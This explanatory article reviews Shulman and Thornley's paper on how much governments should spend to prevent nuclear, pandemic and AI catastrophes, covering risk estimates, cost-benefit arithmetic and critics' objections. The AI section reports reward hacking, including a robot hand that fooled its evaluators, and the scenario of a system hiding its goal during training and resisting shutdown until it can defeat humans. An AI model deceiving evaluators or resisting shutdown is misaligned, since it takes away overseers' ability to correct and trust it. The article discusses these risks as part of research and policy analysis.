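# Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

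## The paper and the ideas it builds on

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, is a philosophy paper about government spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It first appeared online in March 2023 and is now a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on longtermism, which is roughly the view that making humanity's long-term future go well is a key moral priority.

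US agencies already have a test for deciding whether a safety measure is worth its price, which they apply to things like road safety and pollution. Shulman and Thornley argue that if the government applied the same test to catastrophes, it would find that it spends far too little on preventing them, even counting only people now alive. They also advise longtermists to make policy based on this test their political goal, and not to ask governments to go beyond it. Longtermists can still try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the future, and the test would then count whatever those citizens are willing to pay for it. Some longtermists accept the claim about spending but balk at the advice.

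Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, was an adviser to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy when Shulman and Thornley (2024) came out as a working paper. Thornley is a philosopher who did his doctorate at the University of Oxford from 2019 to 2022 and joined its Global Priorities Institute in 2023, according to the university's page *Elliott Thornley*. The Future of Life Institute's profile *Elliott Thornley* lists him at MIT, working on how to ensure that powerful AI agents never resist shutdown.

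### Global and existential catastrophes

In the paper, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They chose that threshold themselves. The term already had several definitions ten years earlier, according to notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) on a conversation with Shulman. The paper's definition is demanding, because a war that killed a billion people would fall well short of it.

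An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for instance by causing extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A collapse does not count if civilization recovers, even after ten thousand years.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* supplies many of the paper's risk estimates, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If both estimates are right, humanity would eventually recover from about 49 out of 50 such wars. Nuclear war therefore ranks near the top of the list of risks for somebody who counts deaths, but fairly low for somebody who cares only about permanent losses.

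A catastrophe can also be existential without being global by the paper's definition, for example if AI systems permanently took control of the world but left most people alive.

### The longtermist argument

Shulman and Thornley use "longtermists" to mean people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, a label many people could accept. Strong longtermism is a bolder thesis, which Thornley himself has defended. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that in many situations the impact on the long-run future is the most important feature of what we do. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, apply the thesis to cases including a society deciding how to spend its money with no restriction on the cause, which is close to the position of a government drawing up a budget.

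The best-known argument for caring so much about extinction has three premises:

1. The expected future population is enormous.
2. The lives of future people are good in expectation.
3. All else equal, it is better if the future contains more good lives.

"Expected" here means an average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Although humanity might die out next century, the average is huge if there is even a modest chance that humanity lasts for millions of years.

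These premises imply that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected future population is 10 trillion and a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the measure saves 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive and adds 10 million future lives. Almost all of its value comes from people who don't exist yet, so it would look worthwhile even if it cost the present generation a great deal. Shulman and Thornley think the argument therefore demands too much for a democratic government to act on it.

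The third premise is probably the one that most people outside philosophy would question. You can think it very important that people have good lives without thinking that each additional happy person makes the world better. Shulman and Thornley do not try to refute the argument, but they point out that even some longtermists reject parts of it, and that some care more about preventing future suffering than about whether future generations exist. They use the name "strong longtermist policy" only for a policy based on the argument's conclusion, that an empty future would be an overwhelming moral loss, and they compare that policy with one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

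### What a cost-benefit test measures

In cost-benefit analysis (CBA), analysts put a money value on all of a policy's benefits and costs, and the policy passes if the benefits are larger. Executive orders have required US agencies to do this for major regulations since the Reagan administration. For a policy that saves lives, the awkward step is putting a money value on a life.

Agencies avoid this problem by pricing small changes in risk. Imagine 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $700 to eliminate the risk, the group would pay $7 million to prevent one death. That $7 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is roughly the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million.

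Researchers can find out what people would pay by asking them, which yields stated preferences, or by observing what they do, which yields revealed preferences. For the latter, they can look at what people spend on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, or how much extra pay workers require to service nuclear reactors or fly new planes. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $700 more than an otherwise identical safe job, the implied VSL is again $7 million. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies of this kind, while European agencies tend to use stated preferences.

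The VSL is an exchange rate between money and small risks of death, not the price at which anyone would agree to die or a measure of what a person is worth. It becomes less reliable as the risks grow. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Many people could not raise that much, and a rate that economists worked out from risks of 1 in 10,000 may not hold at 1 in 100.

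The test also discounts. Agencies shrink future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, so that a benefit of *B* dollars arriving in *t* years counts today as

$$\frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

where *r* is the yearly discount rate. The usual rationale has two parts: money has other uses in the meantime (opportunity cost), and people prefer to have good things sooner (pure time preference). Shulman and Thornley report that the Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3%, and that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. The choice makes a moderate difference over a decade and an immense one over centuries. A benefit worth $1 million when it arrives counts today as follows:

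| Discount rate | Arrives in 10 years | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $820,000 | $138,000 | $50 |
| 3% | $744,000 | $52,000 | 38 cents |
| 7% | $508,000 | $1,150 | effectively nothing |

A standard cost-benefit test is therefore very far from longtermist. It gives almost no weight to people born five centuries from now, so catastrophe prevention can pass only if the deaths it would prevent in the next few decades justify the spending.

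### Earlier versions of the argument

People made versions of this case long before 2023. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments should use cost-benefit analysis on disasters such as asteroid strikes and runaway global warming. Shulman and Thornley cite him as a precedent for their method. They also cite him for a worry similar to theirs about where the longtermist argument leads, which is that if extinction is bad enough, almost any sacrifice to make it less likely seems worthwhile.

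Shulman and Thornley object to calculating an intervention's cost-effectiveness on longtermist assumptions and then judging the result by the thresholds of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which are based on what living people will pay for their own safety. They give Jason Matheny's article "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" (2007) as an example. If trillions of future people are counted among the lives saved, almost anything that affects extinction risk will meet those thresholds, at a total cost that most citizens would never accept. The objection seems right, and it explains why Shulman and Thornley take care to show that their own case for spending holds without counting future generations.

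Seth Baum's 2015 article in *Futures* comes closest to the paper's overall outlook. Baum argued that motivating more work against catastrophes does not require appealing to benefits in the far future. Shulman and Thornley's first claim is the same, but they support it with calculations. Baum also suggested that the far future can inspire people to act on its behalf, and Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a similar role.

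The arithmetic itself had a trial run in October 2021, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). The calculation went like this:

- US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one American life.
- There are about 325 million Americans, so saving all of them would be worth $1,300 trillion.
- Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. The episode treats this as a risk of extinction, which makes the expected loss roughly $217 trillion.
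- Cutting the risk by 1% of itself, from about 16.7% to 16.5%, would therefore be worth about $2.2 trillion.

Shulman thought that a cut of that size would cost far less. According to the programme's summary of his view, the benefit-cost ratio was "likely over 1000:1". The summary also notes that similar reasoning had already helped NASA get money for tracking asteroids, and that Posner and the economist Larry Summers had promoted it. Shulman thought such reasoning hadn't led to more spending because rare disasters seldom hold voters' attention. Spending on flood defences jumps after a big flood and falls as memories fade, although the yearly chance of a flood hasn't changed.

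As a cost-benefit analysis the podcast version is rough. It has no discounting, for one thing. If the deaths averted lay fifty years off, a 3% rate would bring the $2.2 trillion down to about $500 billion, and a 7% rate to about $75 billion. It also relies on a century-long risk of everybody dying. The paper works with a single decade, discounts at up to 7%, and supposes only that 5 billion people die. Its ratios are much lower as a result: the whole package of measures passes narrowly on cautious assumptions and by a little over 20 to 1 on the authors' more generous ones. (Part of the drop presumably reflects the size of the package, since the first few billion dollars ought to buy more safety than the last few.)

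Economists have since reached similar conclusions using other methods. Jones built a formal model of spending to reduce AI risk and found that, in most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations were given no weight.

### From forum post to book chapter

In March 2023, Shulman and Thornley posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many longtermists write. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, issued it as Working Paper 8-2024. Oxford University Press published the book, *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), in hardback on 2 September 2025, with a free electronic edition. Its editors, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), included critics of longtermism as well as supporters.

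Shulman and Thornley made mostly small changes to the paper. A revision updated to 2025 uses newer forecasts and population figures. For instance, they used the forecasting site Metaculus to derive the chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and that figure fell from 9.6% to 7.6%. The most substantial addition was a paragraph giving the less cautious estimates they actually believe, which they wrote after readers on the Forum objected that the package only just passed the test.

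The 2025 revision kept the paper's main inputs. Its central risk estimates still come from Ord's 2020 book, its value of a statistical life (VSL) is the 2021 figure, and the largest item in its costing is the Biden administration's budget request for 2023. The survey of machine learning researchers it cites on AI dates from 2022.

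## How likely a catastrophe is, and what the authors would fund

No global catastrophe, as Shulman and Thornley define it, has ever happened, so they can't take the odds of one from the historical record. They instead use published estimates, mainly Ord's, to calculate that the average American has about a 1% risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within ten years.

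### Where the 1% comes from

Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance that humanity escapes all of them is

$$0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 0.83$$

which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. To get from a century to a decade, Shulman and Thornley suppose that the risk *x* is the same in every decade:

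$$1-(1-x)^{10} = 0.17 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 1.85\%$$

A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, and the world population should stay under 9 billion until 2035, so the average person has at least a 5/9 chance of dying if one happens. Multiplying 5/9 by the 1.85% chance of a catastrophe gives a 1.03% risk of dying in one. About 6.45% of Americans now alive will die of something else in the meantime, which lowers the figure very slightly, to roughly 1%.

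Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Traffic accidents kill about 41,000 Americans a year, or 0.12% of the population over a decade, so eight times would be closer.

Several assumptions go into the 1%, and they don't all push the same way:

| Assumption | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The three risks are independent | Small. Plain addition would give 18%, and if the risks tend to go together the total is a bit under 17%. |
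| Every decade is equally dangerous | Too high if most of the danger comes late in the century, too low if it comes soon. |
| Everybody is equally exposed | Unclear. Americans would be targets in a nuclear war, but they are rich and grow a lot of food. |
| Only 5 billion of 9 billion people die | Too low, since 5 billion is the minimum. |
| Every AI catastrophe in Ord's 10% kills 5 billion people | Too high. |
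| No pandemic kills 5 billion people unless it is also existential | Too low. |
| Every full-scale nuclear war kills 5 billion people | Too high. |

The assumption about AI deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Ord's 10% includes AI takeovers that most people survive. If these made up half of the 10%, the total risk for the century would drop from 17% to about 12.5%, and the risk for the decade from 1.85% to 1.3%. This change is noticeable but small compared with the disagreement over whether Ord's numbers are anywhere near right.

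### The grounds for worrying about war and disease

Shulman and Thornley put the chance of nuclear war this century at about 3%, a little under Ord's figure, and think it would be reckless to assume it is below 1%. Nuclear weapons have existed for only one human lifetime, and in that time there have already been the Cuban Missile Crisis and many accidents and false alarms. Leaders can also gain from brinkmanship, and new technology may upset deterrence.

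They describe other published estimates as roughly in line with these, which seems generous. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez combined expert and superforecaster estimates and arrived at a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the US and Russia. Over a century that compounds to about 32%. Martin Hellman put the yearly chance of a war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban one at 0.02% to 0.5%, which is anywhere from 2% to 39% per century. (Part of the gap is presumably a matter of definition, since a limited exchange of warheads is a nuclear war but not a full-scale one.)

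Most of the deaths would come from famine. In some models, smoke from burning cities would cool the planet for years and kill most crops, and Rodriguez estimated that hunger after a US-Russia exchange would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Other scientists doubt the atmospheric effect would be so severe. Shulman expects fewer warheads, less risk of a nuclear winter and more successful emergency measures, though still billions of deaths. So many full-scale wars might kill fewer than 5 billion people, but the calculation counts them all.

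Shulman and Thornley argue that some diseases are very contagious and some are very deadly, and that nothing obvious prevents someone from engineering one that is both. Covid reached almost every community on earth, and untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it. Pathogens have repeatedly escaped from laboratories. Many countries ran bioweapons programmes in the twentieth century, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise. Far more people have the expertise now. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction.

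### The case about AI as it stood in 2023

AI is the largest of the three risks and, as Shulman and Thornley admit, the most speculative. Ord got his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, strategise and outperform humans in important domains. He put the existential risk from such systems by 2070 at over 10%.

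In the 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%. Shulman and Thornley agreed more with Carlsmith and the survey about timing, but their view of the level of risk was closer to Ord's. They also warned that small changes in wording had shifted researchers' answers to an earlier survey by implausible amounts.

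Shulman and Thornley's argument for taking these numbers seriously starts from how developers train AI. A developer writes a reward function, which scores what the system does, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to score higher. It is very hard to write a function that rewards exactly what the developer wants. One system paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another, which controlled a robot hand, exploited the camera angle so that human evaluators thought it was doing its task.

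A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that looked fine in training. Researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the model still navigated well, but it went to the far right instead of to the coin.

Shulman and Thornley wrote that such failures had mattered little because people could shut a misbehaving system down or change its rewards. They expected this to get harder once a system understood that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. Such a system would have a reason to perform well in training and hide that goal until AI systems were powerful enough to defeat any human response. Competition makes things worse because companies and countries in a race may skimp on testing, and the developer who most underestimates the danger is most likely to deploy first.

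The 2025 revision keeps the remark that these problems have been of little consequence so far, though that is harder to say now. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked growing pressure for regulation to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

### What forecasters have said since

Ord's estimates are high compared with those of professional forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI, and that four months of argument barely changed either group's views.

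The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 4% for nuclear war and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. The median expert gave AI a 12% chance.

Combining the superforecasters' three figures the way Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's gives a risk of about 6.8% by 2100, or 0.9% per decade. That is about half the paper's 1.85%, even though the superforecasters' definition of a catastrophe is much easier to meet. The average person's risk of dying would then be between 0.09% and 0.9% per decade, depending on whether these catastrophes kill a tenth of humanity or nearly everybody. The bottom of that range is slightly below the risk from cars.

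The superforecasters' record on AI is some reason to discount their forecasts about it. The institute has since scored the questions with known answers, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But participants with better short-range accuracy did not hold systematically different views about long-run risk, so the scores don't show which group to believe about it. The experts may also have been an unusually worried group, as 42% of them had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

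*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in which 22 people who disagreed worked through the question together without closing the gap. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Since informed people's estimates differ more than a hundredfold, 1% is one defensible figure among many. Shulman and Thornley reply that their conclusions often require only that the risk exceed some low value. That is fair, but the lower the true risk, the larger the share of it a package must remove to be worth its cost.

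The newest catastrophe forecasts date from May and June 2026. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about how far AI gets by 2030. In the slow scenario it is still a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical work. The median answers were:

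| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Their 10% estimate matches Ord's, but theirs is for an event that might kill 800 million people, so they are still less worried than Ord about the worst outcomes.

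### Timelines and the constant-risk assumption

Shulman and Thornley noted that the dangerous period for AI and pandemics might be more than a decade away, in which case spreading the risk evenly over the century overstates the risk in the next ten years. They thought better preparation in later decades would partly offset this. If powerful AI arrives early, spreading the risk evenly understates the risk in the next ten years.

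The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert saw a 50% chance of it by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047.

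These dates may be too late. The panel expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a human expert three to four hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes in May, before the survey closed.

Even so, the panel's dates make a large difference. If the chance of AGI is 80%, and a quarter of that falls by 2039, the chance of AGI by then is 20%. Multiplying this by Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe given AGI yields a risk of about 4% from AI alone over the next thirteen years or so, if catastrophe follows quickly. Spreading Ord's 10% evenly over the century gives 1.4% for the same period. The panel's direct forecasts are lower, but in the rapid scenario the panel puts as much AI risk before the end of 2030 as the constant-risk method puts in a whole decade. In the slow scenario, the constant-risk method greatly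 overstates the near-term risk.

Pandemic risk doesn't look constant either. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) reports the tournament's forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. The experts' median forecast is 1.2% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, so they place about two-thirds of the century's risk between 2030 and 2050. Superforecasters put the risk at only 4% by 2100 and spread it more evenly over the century.

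### The suite and its price

Shulman and Thornley would spend most of the money on reducing biological risks. The Biden administration's 2023 budget request included protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics. Shulman and Thornley would add safer laboratories, better methods for tracing engineered pathogens to their makers, and more staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They would also build a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for genetic material becoming more common, so it could detect a pathogen nobody had thought to look for.

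The nuclear measures are mostly diplomacy and restraint. They include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, reviving the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, strengthening international inspectors, and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what effects these steps would have. On AI, the government would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, understanding what happens inside neural networks, and developing rules and institutions for AI development.

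| Item | Ten-year cost | Share of cost | Share of estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget ($88.2 billion over five years, doubled) | $176.4 billion | 55% | |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory ($18.4 billion to build, $10.4 billion a year to run) | $122.4 billion | 38% | |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.3% | |
| *All pandemic measures* | *$299.6 billion* | *94%* | *17%* |
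| Nuclear measures | $10 billion | 3% | 28% |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 3% | 56% |
| Total | $319.6 billion | | |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion, which leaves $80 billion for overruns. The last column shows each of Ord's risk estimates (10%, 3% and 5%) as a share of their sum. AI accounts for over half of that risk but only about 3% of the spending.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. Spending should depend on how much safety the next dollar buys, and treaties and research cost less than a national network of monitoring stations. Pandemic measures also help against ordinary pandemics. But the $10 billion for AI is a round guess at what the work "might cost", not based on a specific programme, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the suite's overall benefit they expect from each part. If AI research is as valuable as their risk figures suggest,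 most of the benefit could come from a thirtieth of the budget. If advanced AI arrives early, the order of spending also matters, because safety research that finishes in 2035 is no use against a system built in 2031.

### What anybody spends on AI safety now

According to Shulman and Thornley, the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. They cite Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. They left the claim unchanged in the 2025 revision, when it was almost certainly out of date. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund typically gives $30 million to $40 million a year, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. Those two total roughly $100 million without counting Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy),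 by far the biggest funder.

Donations have grown quickly since. Coefficient is more than doubling its AI safety grants in 2026, and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million, though not all of it for AI safety. Longview's running total for AI risk rose by $177 million in the first half of the year. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses, and some of the money may be counted twice.

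Government funding for AI safety varies by country. In October 2026 Britain announced an extra £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, and £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The nearest American counterpart to the institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The think tank IFP puts the center's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan, and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. To match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget, the US would need to spend $850 million a year.

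American public money also funds AI safety outside the centre (the National Science Foundation has given $20 million in research grants, for example), and much of the centre's work concerns cyberattacks and foreign models more than the deaths of billions. Still, the suite's $10 billion comes to $1 billion a year, more than sixty times the centre's funding. So although the paper's worldwide figure is too low, its criticism of the US government is still well supported.

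The White House has asked for $27 million for the centre in 2027. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Congress has not settled science funding for 2027, and the stopgap law expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

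## The cost-benefit calculation and the objections to it

Shulman and Thornley expect the suite to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the next ten years by at least 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 1.85% to 1.75%. On their most cautious assumptions, the suite would produce $646 billion in benefits at a cost of $400 billion.

### The main sum

Since each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a global catastrophe, cutting the chance of one by 0.1pp cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055pp. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, and discount it at 7% a year:

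$$\frac{181{,}500 \times \$7\text{ million}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\text{ billion}$$

Per American, the government would spend about $1,210 and buy extra safety worth about $1,960, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately make the timing unfavorable by also supposing that the government pays the full $400 billion on the first day. If it paid $40 billion at the start of each year, and the benefit came halfway through the decade on average, the benefit-cost ratio would be about 3.

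Some of the people saved in 2035 would be children who aren't born yet. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people alive in 2025. Counting only those life-years leaves a benefit of $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. They use this figure to argue that governments should spend much more even if future generations don't matter at all.

### More and less generous versions

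Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the suite would reduce the risk. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, just over 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from the larger reduction in risk, which multiplies the benefit by 5. The higher VSL multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

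Shulman and Thornley also run the calculation using years of life, which health economists often prefer to whole lives. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $412 billion, so the suite barely passes. American analysts often cite a threshold of $50,000 for medical treatments, and at that value the benefit is about $206 billion and the suite fails. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular moral significance, and that adjusting it for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would take it above $100,000. Their reply seems fair, but the calculation using years of life still leaves a smaller margin than the main one.

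A separate argument in a footnote needs no forecast of anything unprecedented. David Cutler and Larry Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the US $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth

$$0.002 \times \$16\text{ trillion} = \$32\text{ billion a year}$$

and the suite's pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. The margin is thin, though Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total is now over 1.2 million. Shulman and Thornley say that a cut of one-fifth "seems easily achievable", which is another judgement they don't derive. But the argument covers nearly all of the suite's price, and it deserves more than a footnote.

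Shulman and Thornley leave several benefits out of their main calculation. The suite of interventions would prevent some catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people, and it would save foreigners as well as Americans. They also suggest that agencies should pay more to prevent deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague than deaths on the road, just as the Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended paying more to prevent deaths from cancer.

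### Where the 0.1pp comes from

Everything above depends on how much the suite reduces the risk, which Shulman and Thornley estimate with a thought experiment rather than a calculation. They imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which vary in whatever we are uncertain about, in proportion to the evidence, so if there is a 55% chance that a Democrat wins the next presidential election, a Democrat wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the suite would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, and call this a low bar.

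The thought experiment illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. By Shulman and Thornley's estimate, about 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds suffer a catastrophe in the decade. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would therefore mean preventing about 5% of catastrophes, and reducing it by 0.5 points would mean preventing about 27%. Preventing 5% sounds modest for $400 billion, but 27% is a lot to expect from wastewater monitoring, diplomacy and research grants, some of which might achieve nothing.

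Reversing the calculation shows how much the suite must achieve to be worth its price. The table uses the cautious figures of $7 million and 7%, and spreads Ord's estimates for the century evenly over its decades.

| Spending | Cut in the decade's risk needed to break even | Share of the targeted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whole suite, $400 billion | 0.062pp, or 1 in 1,600 | 3% |
| Pandemic measures, $300 billion | 0.046pp, or 1 in 2,200 | 15% |
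| Nuclear measures, $10 billion | 0.0015pp, or 1 in 65,000 | 0.3% |
| AI safety and governance, $10 billion | 0.0015pp, or 1 in 65,000 | 0.15% |

If the only benefit counted is preventing global catastrophes, the pandemic measures need to remove a sizeable share of pandemic risk to be worthwhile. That share is somewhat less than 15%, because Ord's figure leaves out pandemics from which humanity would recover. The COVID-19 argument is probably the better one for these measures. The AI spending needs to reduce risk only very slightly. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, who put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12% by 2100, should think the spending worthwhile if it removes about a tenth of that risk, assuming such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people.

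Lower risk estimates matter more for the whole suite. On the tournament superforecasters' figures, the suite would have to remove about 4% of the risk to break even if the risk of death per decade is 0.9%, or 38% if it is 0.09%.

### Ord's objections to the numbers

When the paper appeared on the Forum in 2023, Toby Ord was sympathetic to the project but doubted that the calculation would justify enough spending. He objected, among other things, that Shulman and Thornley had tested a package of spending on its average return, when cost-benefit analysis is supposed to judge each additional piece. Suppose the first $200 billion cuts the risk by 0.08pp and the second $200 billion cuts it by 0.02pp. The first reduction is worth $517 billion, so that spending passes. The second is worth only $129 billion, so that spending fails, even though the package as a whole passes. A government that applied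 the test properly would stop at $200 billion.

Thornley agreed that this was important and that a fuller analysis would have to address it. But he replied that the main calculation makes several conservative assumptions, and that with more reasonable ones each measure would plausibly pass the cost-benefit test by itself. This is easy to believe about the AI research but harder to judge for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would cost $122 billion and share its benefits with the other pandemic measures.

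Ord also warned that analysts usually disapprove of basing a large funding decision on speculative estimates. A programme that only just passes a cost-benefit test on educated guesses would not be a high priority even if the guesses were right. Thornley accepted that this was a major problem, but pointed out that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. However, an official has little reason to assume the estimate is unbiased when the people who chose the figure of 0.1 percentage points are also arguing for the spending.

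Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of what a disaster would cost, but the cost-benefit calculation still lacks an estimate of how much a given programme lowers the odds of one. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though nobody can say how large it is. That may be a good reason to do something, but a finance ministry would still need to know how much to spend.

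Ord also objected that the argument doesn't work in many countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the US, and its government values a life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the American $11.8 million. The benefits to Britain are therefore about 1/25 as large. Shulman and Thornley's generous estimate of $8.05 trillion becomes $322 billion, below the $400 billion cost. Britain could not justify buying the suite on its own, even if everything went as well as they expect. It could probably justify the AI part, because even when the cautious estimate of the benefit is also divided by 25, $10 billion of AI work breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1 in 2,600.

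Thornley answered that countries can share the costs. In the paper's example, a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the US alone on the cautious assumptions, but worth the cost for a coalition. Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when everyone would gain, and that relying on them weakens the claim that governments need nothing beyond cost-benefit analysis. Thornley agreed, but found some hope in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis had suggested that the US would gain by acting alone, and would gain more if others joined.

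It was this exchange with Ord that led Thornley to add the 20-to-1 estimate to the paper.

### Why 5 billion deaths

Another reader asked why the paper's threshold for a global catastrophe was so much higher than usual. Thornley answered that he and Shulman chose 5 billion deaths because they thought the benefit-cost ratio would then exceed 1 without counting smaller disasters. He was not sure that it would with the more common thresholds of 1 billion deaths or a tenth of the population.

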